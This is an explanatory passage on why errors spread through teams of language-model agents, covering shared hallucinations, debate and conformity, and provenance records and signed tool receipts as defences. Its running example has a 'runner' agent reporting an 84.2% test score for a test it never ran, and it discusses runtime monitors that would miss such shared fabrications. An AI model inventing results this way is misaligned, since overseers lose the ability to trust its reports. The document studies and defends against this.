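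Programmers at two universities independently wrote versions of the same program for an experiment. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. This can happen without any copying, because several people may misunderstand the same confusing case in a specification.

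Supporters of N-version programming objected, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the experiment had examined only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't make extra versions useless. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several diverse versions were more reliable than a single good one, and worth the cost where failure is expensive. Other engineers questioned an assumption in Hatton's calculation about how much a vote among three versions improves on one.

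Cost was the main obstacle at the time, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. But 27 people probably differed more in how they approached the problem than 27 runs of one model would.

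### Inventions that recur and inventions that don't

Anthropic asked 30 agents, all built on the same model, to create a game together, and 18 of them independently named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic calls this low variance, meaning that agents with the same model and similar context tend to make the same choice even when they have countless others. It expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more. The example isn't evidence about factual errors, because a branch name can't be true or false.

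Invented software packages are better evidence, because anyone can check whether a package exists. In one experiment, researchers took 500 prompts that had led models from 2023 and 2024 to recommend a nonexistent package, and reran each one ten times. The same invented name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Checking the answer with a second run would therefore have exposed the names that never came back, but would have seemed to confirm the ones that always did.

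The split also depends on the model. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compared two models, LLaDA and Dream, on prompts where both had hallucinated. LLaDA mostly repeated a single wrong answer on 70% of these prompts, while Dream did so on 19%.

Asking a different model exposes more inventions, but how many more depends on whether one counts distinct inventions or every time they appear. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 answers to programming prompts from five recent models. The models invented 2,282 different package names, and only 104 of these, under 5%, were invented by all five. But those 104 names came up so often that they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model mentioned an invented package, or 42%. A developer who encounters an invented package therefore has a fair chance of seeing one that all five models invent. These counts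 cover the whole collection, so they don't show how often two models invent the same name in answer to the same question.

Over half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by a single edit. Churilov suggests that models learn informal names from the same online tutorials, or extend a naming convention too far. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* found a similar pattern for the programming language Rust, where 39% of the names that models invented most often clearly came from another language or system. However, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly invent one-off names, which fits Churilov's count of distinct names better than the count of mentions.

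A request that assumes something exists can also lead many models to invent it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 openly available models on requests that no one could fulfil. When a request named a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript package, the models went along with it 94% of the time, compared with 14% when the request misspelled the name of a real one. An orchestrator that asks for "a summary of the test results" when nobody has run the test may create the same risk of fabrication for every agent it asks.

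Whether a second run exposes a fabrication also depends on the form of the answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can work even when fewer than half the runs are right, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. Many scores near the runner's 84.2% are equally plausible, so a second runner that also skipped the test would probably report a different one, and the mismatch would give the team a reason to investigate. If the runner had reported "all tests passed", a second fabrication would probably have matched it word for word.

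### Choosing what to vary

A developer who wants checkers to fail on different items can give them different models, prompts, tools or evidence. The company that made a model is only a rough guide to which errors it will miss. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on faulty items after controlling for capability and type of task, and the models from Google and Writer made nearly identical mistakes. Measuring how often two candidates miss the same planted errors is safer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of committees of different models had a low enough correlation for voting to help.

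There is less evidence about varying the prompts. Kohli's panel was still worth about two votes under three different prompts, but all the judges seem to have received the same prompt each time. *Refusing the Impossible* suggests that framing matters. Models produced unfounded code for 64% of the impossible requests when these sounded like routine documentation work, and for 43% to 44% when they sounded like a question from a learner or a casual user. A reviewer may therefore catch more errors when asked "did this test take place?" than when asked to approve a finished paragraph, though the experiment didn't test models reviewing another agent's work.

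Combining different kinds of checkers can catch more errors. In Singh and Pawar's financial chain, GPT-4o missed 28.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output, and the number matcher missed 8.1%. Both missed 2.3%, the rate expected if their misses were independent. The two tools fail for different reasons. A language model may accept a plausible figure, while a matching program may fail on an unusual number format.

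By the final report, that advantage had shrunk. If the checkers' errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 16%. They missed 24%, probably because many of the original figures were no longer in the text. Missing evidence can therefore make checkers more likely to miss the same errors, even when they otherwise have little in common.

The reviewer in the running example has the same problem, as would any other reviewer the team added, whichever company trained it. A single model with access to the runner's trace could reject the paragraph, but without that access, even nine models with perfectly independent judgment would probably approve it.

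## When discussion between agents corrects an error and when it spreads it

Checkers that work separately can't point out each other's mistakes, so a developer might let them talk before they decide, usually through multi-agent debate. A debate can bring out a fact that only one agent noticed, but it can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer.

### The procedure and the hope behind it

A typical debate has four steps:

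1. Each agent answers the question alone and writes out its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer. The team may repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds.
4. The agents' final answers count as votes, and the most common one wins.

Debate between agents became popular with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Yilun Du and colleagues. They reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 did better after debating than a single agent on tasks including arithmetic and writing biographies. On reasoning problems, debate also beat a majority vote among agents that had not talked to each other.

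Later studies used stricter comparisons because a debate uses far more computing than a single round of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debates between copies of one model often fail to beat a vote among independent answers when both use the same amount of computing. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with agents that reconsidered their answers alone. On a set of hard exam questions, agents working alone did at least as well as those that debated, for all three models tested.

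### Right answers lost and wrong answers fixed

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested teams of three agents on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), academic and professional subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They formed ten teams from three models, GPT-4o-mini (the strongest), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (the weakest). In each of five runs, each team answered 100 questions from each benchmark, with two rounds of debate. The table gives the change in majority-vote accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the teams.

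| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Across all ten teams, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonsenseQA. Changes of a point or two could easily be chance, but some drops are much larger.

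Wynn and colleagues found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though they show this in bar charts without printing the counts. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent on the team agreed with it. Telling agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer didn't help, and in many cases they gave up right answers more often.

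A surplus of spoiled answers doesn't have to mean that agents find wrong arguments more convincing. The effect of a discussion on the agents' average accuracy is

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × f − p × b

where p is the share of answers that were right at the start, f is the share of wrong answers that the discussion fixes, and b is the share of right answers that it spoils. If 90% of the answers start out right, f has to be nine times as large as b just to break even.

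*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) provides the counts needed to see when discussion corrects an error and when it spreads it. Two models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B, answered multiple-choice questions alone, then read each other's reasoning and answered again.

| Subject and model | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right afterwards |
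|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Phi-3 | 35 of 58 | 20 of 23 | 1 of 35 | 54 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2 | 51 of 58 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 51 | 54 |
| Machine learning, Phi-3 | 104 of 110 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 104 | 108 |
| Machine learning, Gemma-2 | 105 of 110 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 105 | 107 |
| Networking, Phi-3 | 82 of 98 | 11 of 16 | 3 of 82 | 90 |
| Networking, Gemma-2 | 89 of 98 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 89 | 88 |

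In networking, discussion corrected more than half of Gemma-2's errors and made only 7% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell slightly because it had far fewer errors than right answers to begin with. Phi-3 gained the most in cybersecurity, where it started far behind its partner. Discussion had good results overall, correcting 51 answers and making 16 wrong, but more than a third of the corrections came from Phi-3 in cybersecurity.

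Sakib and Das also propose a runtime monitor, meaning a check that operates while the agents are still working. It measures how different two agents' reasoning is:

distance = 1 − similarity of the two explanations

A large distance between the two agents' explanations is supposed to signal that the answer should be rechecked, but the paper never tests whether it predicts an error. The gains in the table come from exchanging reasoning, so they don't show what the monitor adds. The monitor would probably miss a fabricated result that both agents had accepted, because their explanations would be similar.

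### Why talk alone may leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five agents with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
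| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. The two methods are tied across the other six sets. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief works like a bag of coloured balls. Suppose three agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each draws a ball at random and gives that answer, so it has a 60% chance of being right. It puts the ball back, then adds one matching ball for each answer the team gave, including its own.

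| Right answers in the team | Chance of this | New chance that an agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances in the middle column, is again 60%. Some discussions make the agents more accurate and others make them less accurate, but their average accuracy doesn't change. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value.

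The discussion adds no information in this example, but it makes the agents' votes less independent because they have all added the same balls. After one round, the chance that all three are wrong rises from 6.4% to 7.8%, and the chance that the majority is right falls from 64.8% to 64.2%.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the main case, the agents are identical and all read each other. The average can drift when three agents stand in a line and read only their neighbours. If each starts with one ball of each kind and only the agent at one end answers correctly, their chances of being right become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent then reads answers that are right 38.3% of the time on average, so its own 40% should fall a little in the next round.

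A more important assumption is that agents only count answers. Drawing balls from a bag doesn't describe an agent that reads a proof and finds the mistake in its own work. Real agents may do this, but in Choi and colleagues' tests their average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

Choi and colleagues tested debates in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. This method requires someone who already knows the right answer, although for some tasks a program can partly fill that role, for example by running the code that two agents disagree about. When Choi and colleagues used the majority's answer in place of the right one, debate improved but on average still did worse than a vote without any debate.

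### Unanimous and wrong

Debate can leave accuracy about the same while making agreement among agents a much less reliable sign that they are right. In *PACE* (2026), agents built on Llama 3.1 8B debated difficult exam questions. They were right 56.7% of the time, about the same as a vote among independent answers (58.1%), but they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Batra and colleagues found the same tendency in all three of their small models, even though debate raised accuracy by about one point in two of them.

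Agents may reach this agreement by giving in to the group. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured such conformity with BenchForm, a test of 3,299 reasoning questions. The model being tested answers last, after six scripted peers that normally all give the same answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong with peers present. For the largest model in each of five series, including GPT-4o, it averaged:

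- 23.5% when the peers gave a wrong answer
- 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer
- 47.2% when the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer

In the last case, models seem to have rejected a right answer because unreliable peers supported it. Nobody told the models which earlier answers were wrong, so they must have detected the peers' unreliability in some other way. Increasing the number of earlier rounds from one to five raised Llama 3 70B's conformity to trusted peers from 33.9% to 44.4%. Larger models were usually more independent. When the peers simply gave a wrong answer, Qwen2 7B abandoned 95.3% of its right answers, while the 72B version abandoned 28.9%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

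A debate transcript may hide this conformity. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that agents contradicted each other less after a debate, but their explanations had less in common. In the extreme case, an agent gave a new answer without any reasoning. In the paper's alternative format, agents give grounds for each claim they make, then say whether they agree with each of the others' claims and why. This made their explanations more similar, although similar explanations can still be wrong.

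### Honest agents with a false premise

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that all try to answer correctly, though some have read a false passage. This is closer to a sincere fabrication than BenchForm, where the peers follow a script. Three agents discussed questions about common sense, facts or morals for up to five turns. The passage supported a wrong answer, and the agents had no warning that it might be false.

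Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among agents that had not talked to each other, with the same number of them misled. Without that comparison, a debate with one misled agent can look robust just because the other two outnumber it.

When one of the three agents was misled, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misled agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all three agents were misled, debate often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. A vote cannot correct a misled majority, but agents that read each other's reasoning may start to question the passage. Debates in which all three agents were misled still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

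More turns didn't push teams further towards the wrong answer, and the agents mostly converged. When an agent that hadn't read the passage disagreed with the misled agent, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than the answer of any other colleague it disagreed with. But the misled agent disagreed with its colleagues far more often, so it had more chances to persuade them. Colleagues adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

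In teams of five answering common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 75–87% with no misled agents to 37–58% when all five were misled. A larger team can outvote one misled member, but that doesn't correct the member's belief. Only 10% to 36% of the misled agents that started out wrong had the right answer at the end. The rest may carry the false premise into later work.

True evidence sometimes spread better than false evidence. On common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The agents already knew something about these subjects, which probably helped them recognise a good argument. The difference between true and false evidence was smaller on factual questions and absent for one model.

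That may also explain why a warning worked here. Adding a sentence that said the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents were misled, without significantly lowering it when the passage was true. In Bronder's experiment, by contrast, an "unchecked" mark seemed to discourage the use of correct records. Bronder's model had only the record to rely on, just as an agent that receives the runner's 84.2% has only that figure.

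These effects are probably larger than those of ordinary misinformation, because Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports broadly similar results for models that judge a debate between others. Judges that started with a true belief gained 4.0 to 7.9 points in accuracy during the debate, and those that started with a false one lost 1.7 to 12.6.

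### Discussions that bring in evidence

The best case for discussion comes from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. They had pairs of different models look for mistakes in another model's work, which is close to what a reviewer does. In one version, the debaters had to defend opposite positions and win over a judge. In another, they had to reach a consensus. In the third, they collaborated by adding missing evidence and accepting each other's good points, and they also had to quote their source material. A program checked that each quotation matched the source exactly.

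The table gives F2 scores for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over ten runs. F2 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms.

| Method | F2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
| Llama alone | 77.3 |
| Debate to win | 62.1 |
| Debate to reach consensus | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

Collaborative debate beat GPT-4o-mini alone by only 2.6 points, but extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. With the same number of tokens, debate also beat repeated answers from either model. It beat a vote between the two models even when the vote used 28 model calls.

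How the agents were instructed to debate mattered much more than whether they debated. Debaters trying to win misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims, while those seeking consensus often dropped the disagreement without working out who was right. A weaker partner could also cancel the benefit. GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4 in collaborative debates with Mistral-Small, slightly less than it scored alone.

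Discussion has a clearer advantage when each agent holds different evidence. In another experiment in *PACE*, no agent had all the information needed to answer. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the best voting method. But a single agent that received all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about 3% as many tokens. A developer who can give all the evidence to one agent should usually do that before setting up a debate.

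Repeated criticism can help as well. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), one agent proposed a way to handle a question, a reviewer criticised it, and an arbiter settled their disagreements. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, rose for every model as the number of review rounds increased from zero to three. The baseline had no review, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

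Most of these experiments used small or older models, and newer ones may do better. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, groups of Mythos 5 agents usually chose the right option, while the other models' groups usually didn't. That experiment tested how well agents share true facts, so it doesn't show that the same groups would expose an invented one.

In the running example, a debate over the 84.2% would probably change nothing. The analyst, the writer and the reviewer all take the figure from the runner, so their first answers aren't independent and they have nothing to disagree about. Chen and colleagues' collaborative method skips the debate when the first answers match, so it wouldn't hold one here.

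Now suppose the reviewer opens the runner's trace and finds no call to the test program. The reviewer has the only outside evidence but is outnumbered two to one, so a vote would approve the figure. A discussion could correct the error if the reviewer shows the others the trace and they respond to what it contains instead of just counting who agrees. If the reviewer only says it is confident the test never ran, the others have little reason to believe it over the runner.

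## Passing evidence and records of origin along with a result

In most teams, agents pass on a sentence like the runner's without the trace that would show whether anyone ran the test. Developers can have agents attach evidence, such as the file that the test program wrote, the command that produced it, or a signed record of the run. A claim's provenance is a record of where it came from and how agents changed it. Early systems standardised the documents that agents exchange, while newer ones try to tie each claim to the run that produced it.

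### Fixed documents and follow-up questions

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, used the term "cascading hallucinations" for the errors that build up when developers simply chain language models together. They compared free-text messages between agents to the telephone game. To address this, they made agents exchange structured documents with a set format for each role. A product manager agent writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, and engineers write code from that design. All the documents go into a shared pool, and each agent takes the ones its role needs.

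A fixed format makes gaps visible. For example, an engineer who receives a design without interfaces can tell that something is missing. But the format doesn't show whether the entries are true. The first versions of MetaGPT missed errors during review, which Hong and colleagues blame on hallucination. They then had the engineer agent run its code and tests, with up to three retries.

| System | How well the code ran (1 to 4) | Human corrections needed |
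|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| MetaGPT, without running the code | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| MetaGPT, with running the code | 3.75 | 0.83 |

MetaGPT's code ran much better than ChatDev's even when the agents hadn't test-run it, but people had to correct it almost as often. Adding test runs cut the corrections by almost two-thirds. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the documents, because ChatDev and MetaGPT differ in many other ways. Hong and colleagues also didn't count invented results. In the later test by Xie and colleagues, one false notice reached every agent in a MetaGPT team despite its fixed documents and tester.

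The agents in *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) write software by talking to each other. Normally one agent gives an instruction and the other carries it out. Qian and colleagues tried to reduce errors by having the second agent first ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, and answer only once it has them. They call this communicative dehallucination. Without it, the share of programs free of placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%, and the share that ran fell from 88% to 84%.

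Qian and colleagues use "coding hallucinations" to mean code that is incomplete, doesn't run or doesn't match the request. A program that ran perfectly but displayed an invented accuracy score could do well on all their measures. Asking for details is still a good habit, and the analyst in the running example could ask the runner for its output file. But if the runner makes up an answer, the analyst has two unsupported claims instead of one. ChatDev also passes only the agreed solution from one phase to the next, so later agents wouldn't see the exchange.

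Each team of researchers found its own system better. In the ChatDev experiments, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so they are a poor basis for choosing between documents and dialogue.

### Files and citations in current systems

Claude Research, the team of search agents described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, adds citations in a separate step. According to a summary by the software vendor ZenML, the lead agent combines the subagents' findings, and a citation agent then goes through the documents and the report to find where each citation belongs. In systems like this, a subagent can save its full output to a file and return only the path, so the lead agent doesn't have to retype the contents.

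In a separate citation step, one agent compares the report with its sources, but it starts with a finished claim and looks for a document to fit it. Given the runner's 84.2%, it might find nothing and report the gap, which would be useful. It might instead attach last month's log because the same test appears in it.

Developers can ask for evidence earlier, when they assign the work. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a delegation prompt as a contract with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. In their example, a subagent has to find out why a PDF schedule is out of date and return the cause, one minimal fix, and the file and line number that support its answer. The subagent could still invent a line number, but the receiver could catch the error within seconds by opening the file and checking that line.

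Anthropic also advises developers to record how context moved through an agent's steps. The record helps people investigate a failure later, but it helps the next agent only if that agent can read it.

### A vocabulary for origins

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for describing provenance long before teams of language models existed. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

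- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a data set or an idea.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word covers much more than AI agents.

Standard relations connect them. Suppose the runner had really tested the new method. The test run, an activity, used the 500 items and generated an output file. The runner was associated with that run and acted on behalf of the developer. The 84.2% was derived from the output file, the gain of 6.1 points from the 84.2% and the baseline, and "clearly better" from the gain.

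A team that discovers a false score can follow these links forward to every statement that depends on it, including "clearly better", which contains no number to search for.

A result doesn't necessarily derive from everything used in producing it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Likewise, an analyst might open a file and then ignore it. Whoever writes a PROV record decides whether one thing derives from another.

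PROV also allows entities to be "real or imaginary". A companion standard sets constraints that can expose contradictions within a record, such as an agent using a file before it existed. But a consistent record of a test that never took place is still valid PROV, because the model provides a vocabulary and doesn't check the facts.

### The runner's hand-off as a record

The team could require a record with every measurement. The table compares what an honest runner could put in that record with what a runner that invented the score could put there.

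| Field | If the test ran | If the runner invented the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 84.2% accuracy, 421 of 500 correct | The same |
| Command | The exact command, with the versions of the method and the scoring program | A plausible command that nobody ran |
| Time | When the run started and finished | A plausible time |
| Raw output | Path to a file with 500 answers and their marks | No such file |
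| Hash of the raw output | A fingerprint computed from the file | Nothing to compute it from |
| Author of the record | The software that ran the command | The runner |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so changing a single answer in the file produces a different one. The analyst, or preferably an ordinary program, can open the output file, recompute the hash and count the correct answers.

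The runner can't honestly fill in the raw output field, or the hash that depends on it. A model can write a command or a time as easily as it wrote the score. It can also write 64 random characters that look like a hash, so the receiver has to recompute the hash, not just check that the field is filled.

The same record also helps detect the other errors that could produce this sentence. Its date or version would reveal a stale score, and the output file would show any blank answers marked as correct. If an outsider had edited the file after the run, the hash would no longer match.

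The analyst's figure of 6.1 also needs a record, which should point to the runner's record and to those of the two earlier runs behind the 78.1% baseline. Otherwise the evidence reaches the analyst but not the writer, who again receives only a number.

This still isn't enough if the runner can write files. It could make up 500 answers, save them and compute a correct hash of the file, and all the checks on the file would pass. A required field might encourage fabrication, since models often go along with a request that assumes something exists. The analyst therefore also needs to know that the runner didn't write the record.

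### Receipts that the model can't write

The runtime, the ordinary software that carries out a model's tool calls, can keep its own record of them. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that works this way:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime performs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some key facts and the time.
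3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It writes its answer and labels each claim with the ID of the receipt that supports it.
5. A checking program looks up each ID and compares the claim with the receipt.

The signature is a code computed from the receipt and the key, so the model can't produce a valid one by itself. If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the checker has found a fabricated tool call. If it cites no receipt, the checker marks the claim as ungrounded. The runner's 84.2% would fail in one of these two ways because the runtime never ran the test program.

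Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic responses, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. NabaOS detected 94.2% of the fabricated tool calls, 87.6% of the wrong counts and 78.4% of the invented sources. It raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

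The test also favoured receipts, because each fabricated call cited an ID that didn't exist. A model that invents a score might cite nothing, or cite a real but unrelated call. The models supply the labels themselves, and did so in only about 85% to 92% of cases. NabaOS cautiously treats unlabelled responses as ungrounded, but 71.2% of ungrounded claims in the test were correct, so a team that discarded them all would lose many true statements.

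A smaller weakness in Basu's design is that the signature does not cover the number of results. In the paper's formula, it covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, although according to the paper, changing that number would invalidate the signature. A checker should therefore recount the results from the stored output, which the hash does protect.

Zero-knowledge proofs, the alternative in Basu's title, can show that a particular model produced a particular output. They don't show that the output is true, because a model can run exactly as designed and still invent a test score. In the systems Basu discusses, they also take minutes per query.

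### Who holds the signing key

A receipt signed by the runtime is little use to someone who distrusts the company running the agent, because that company holds the key and could sign anything. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service the agent calls should instead sign a receipt of what it received and returned. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log where changes to old entries are detectable. The owner can then find and check the receipts without relying on the agent or its operator.

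This arrangement is still rare. Figuera reviews seven related projects, including two proposals submitted to the internet standards body IETF. In six of them, the agent or the operator's own software signs. The exception is Signet, in which the server that handles a tool call also signs its response.

The simpler receipts are probably enough for most fabricated results. A company that operates all four agents in the running example wants to know whether its model made something up and has no reason to forge its own receipts. Figuera's design is more useful when the runner belongs to a supplier who might rewrite the log.

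Even then, a receipt may not cover the runner's test, because a supplier that tests a method on its own computers doesn't call any outside service, so nobody independent can sign one. A missing receipt could mean that the agent never made the call or that the service doesn't issue receipts. Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to issue them yet. A service could also collude with the operator to sign a false receipt.

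Figuera's receipts contain hashes of the input and output, not the data itself. To check a score, the owner would still need to obtain the original output and compare it with the hash.

### Genuine evidence for the wrong claim

Suppose the runner tested the old method properly and has a valid receipt for that test. The writer then attaches the receipt to a sentence about the new method. The output file exists and the hash matches, but the evidence supports a different claim.

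*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes a single hash from several items, including the exact claim, its position in the agent's output, the supporting passage, the steps that led up to the claim and the version of the source. Moving the evidence to another claim, run or version changes the hash. The method detected 1,275 of 1,280 such swaps. When only the claim had been swapped, the combined hash exposed 99% of cases, compared with 18% when a citation and a log were stored separately and 23% when they shared a run number. Creating and checking the records took about two milliseconds per run.

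This protects the link between a claim and its evidence only after the agent has made that link. If the runner itself cites the old method's results for the new method, the receipt will preserve the mistake. Someone has to compare what the claim means with what the evidence contains to find it.

Hu and colleagues keep this comparison between claim and source separate. Their basic rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage. In one test, the system rejected all 144 records that the researchers had tampered with, but it accepted all 16 claims that matched the source's wording but were not supported by it. The rule would accept "the new method reaches 84.2% accuracy" even if the cited passage said that the new method never reached 84.2% accuracy. In a separate test, a stricter check for conflicts wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, and 9.4% when the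 errors were of kinds new to it.

Scientific writing has the same problem. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a survey, says that MetaGPT "substantially reduces hallucination" compared with less constrained teams. The MetaGPT paper is real, and MetaGPT did produce code that worked better in its main experiments, but those experiments didn't count hallucinations. Even if a receipt proved that the survey's writers had opened the paper, their claim would still go beyond the evidence.

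### Checking each claim against a lineage graph

Receipts cover what a tool returned, but agents also exchange many claims that don't come from a tool. Xie and colleagues, who modelled how errors spread, also built a defence that tracks these claims by intercepting every message between agents. It records them in a lineage graph, where each point is a claim with its source and time, and the links show which claims support or contradict each other.

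A message goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into atomic claims, each small enough to check by itself. "The new method reaches 84.2%, so it beats the old one" would become two claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with those the graph already lists as confirmed. If they imply the new claim, it passes. If they contradict it, the system blocks it. Otherwise it counts as uncertain.
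3. The system decides whether to investigate the uncertain claims. In Speed mode, it passes them on with a warning. In Balanced mode, it investigates only those from influential agents, such as the one that combines the others' work. In Strict mode, it investigates all of them.
4. To investigate a claim, the system searches for outside evidence and asks GPT-4o-mini to judge it. True claims join the confirmed ones, and false ones get blocked. Claims that remain unresolved go forward with a warning, but later claims can't use them as confirmation.
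5. If a message contains a blocked claim, the system holds the message back. It returns only the rejected claim to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, the system removes the claim and sends the rest.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on teams built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and planted a false claim in each run. They compared the defence with self-reflection, in which agents review their own messages before sending them.

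| Defence | Runs that kept the false claim out of the final product | Runs with a usable product free of the claim | Tokens per usable product | Seconds per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed mode and delivered five more usable products per hundred runs. The share of runs that deliver a usable product matters because a defence can also keep a claim out by halting the work. Two rival methods kept the claim out of 76% and 79% of runs but delivered a usable product in only 16% and 11%.

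The abstract reports that the defence prevents infection in at least 89% of runs, but 89% is the average for the weakest mode. Speed mode protected only 58.3% of LangGraph runs when the false claim sounded like company policy. When the claim sounded like a security warning, each of the three modes protected 76.7% of LangGraph runs.

Confirming a false claim would be especially harmful because the system would then use it to judge later ones. In a small test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly confirmed 20.5% of the claims that should have stayed unconfirmed. The smaller model that Xie and colleagues chose for this comparison wrongly confirmed 2.3%, and a larger version of it wrongly confirmed none. The percentages fit a test of about 52 claims, so the true rates could be quite different.

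The planted claims were also easier to check than an invented measurement. Many concerned things like data sources or facts in reference works, and the researchers built the knowledge base that the system searched. No reference work confirms or contradicts the runner's 84.2%. Speed mode would pass it on with a warning, and so would Balanced mode unless the runner counted as influential. Strict mode would look for evidence, find none and probably pass it on with a warning too. To stop the score, the system would need access to the runtime's receipts and a rule that blocks any measurement without a receipt.

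### Records that nobody acts on

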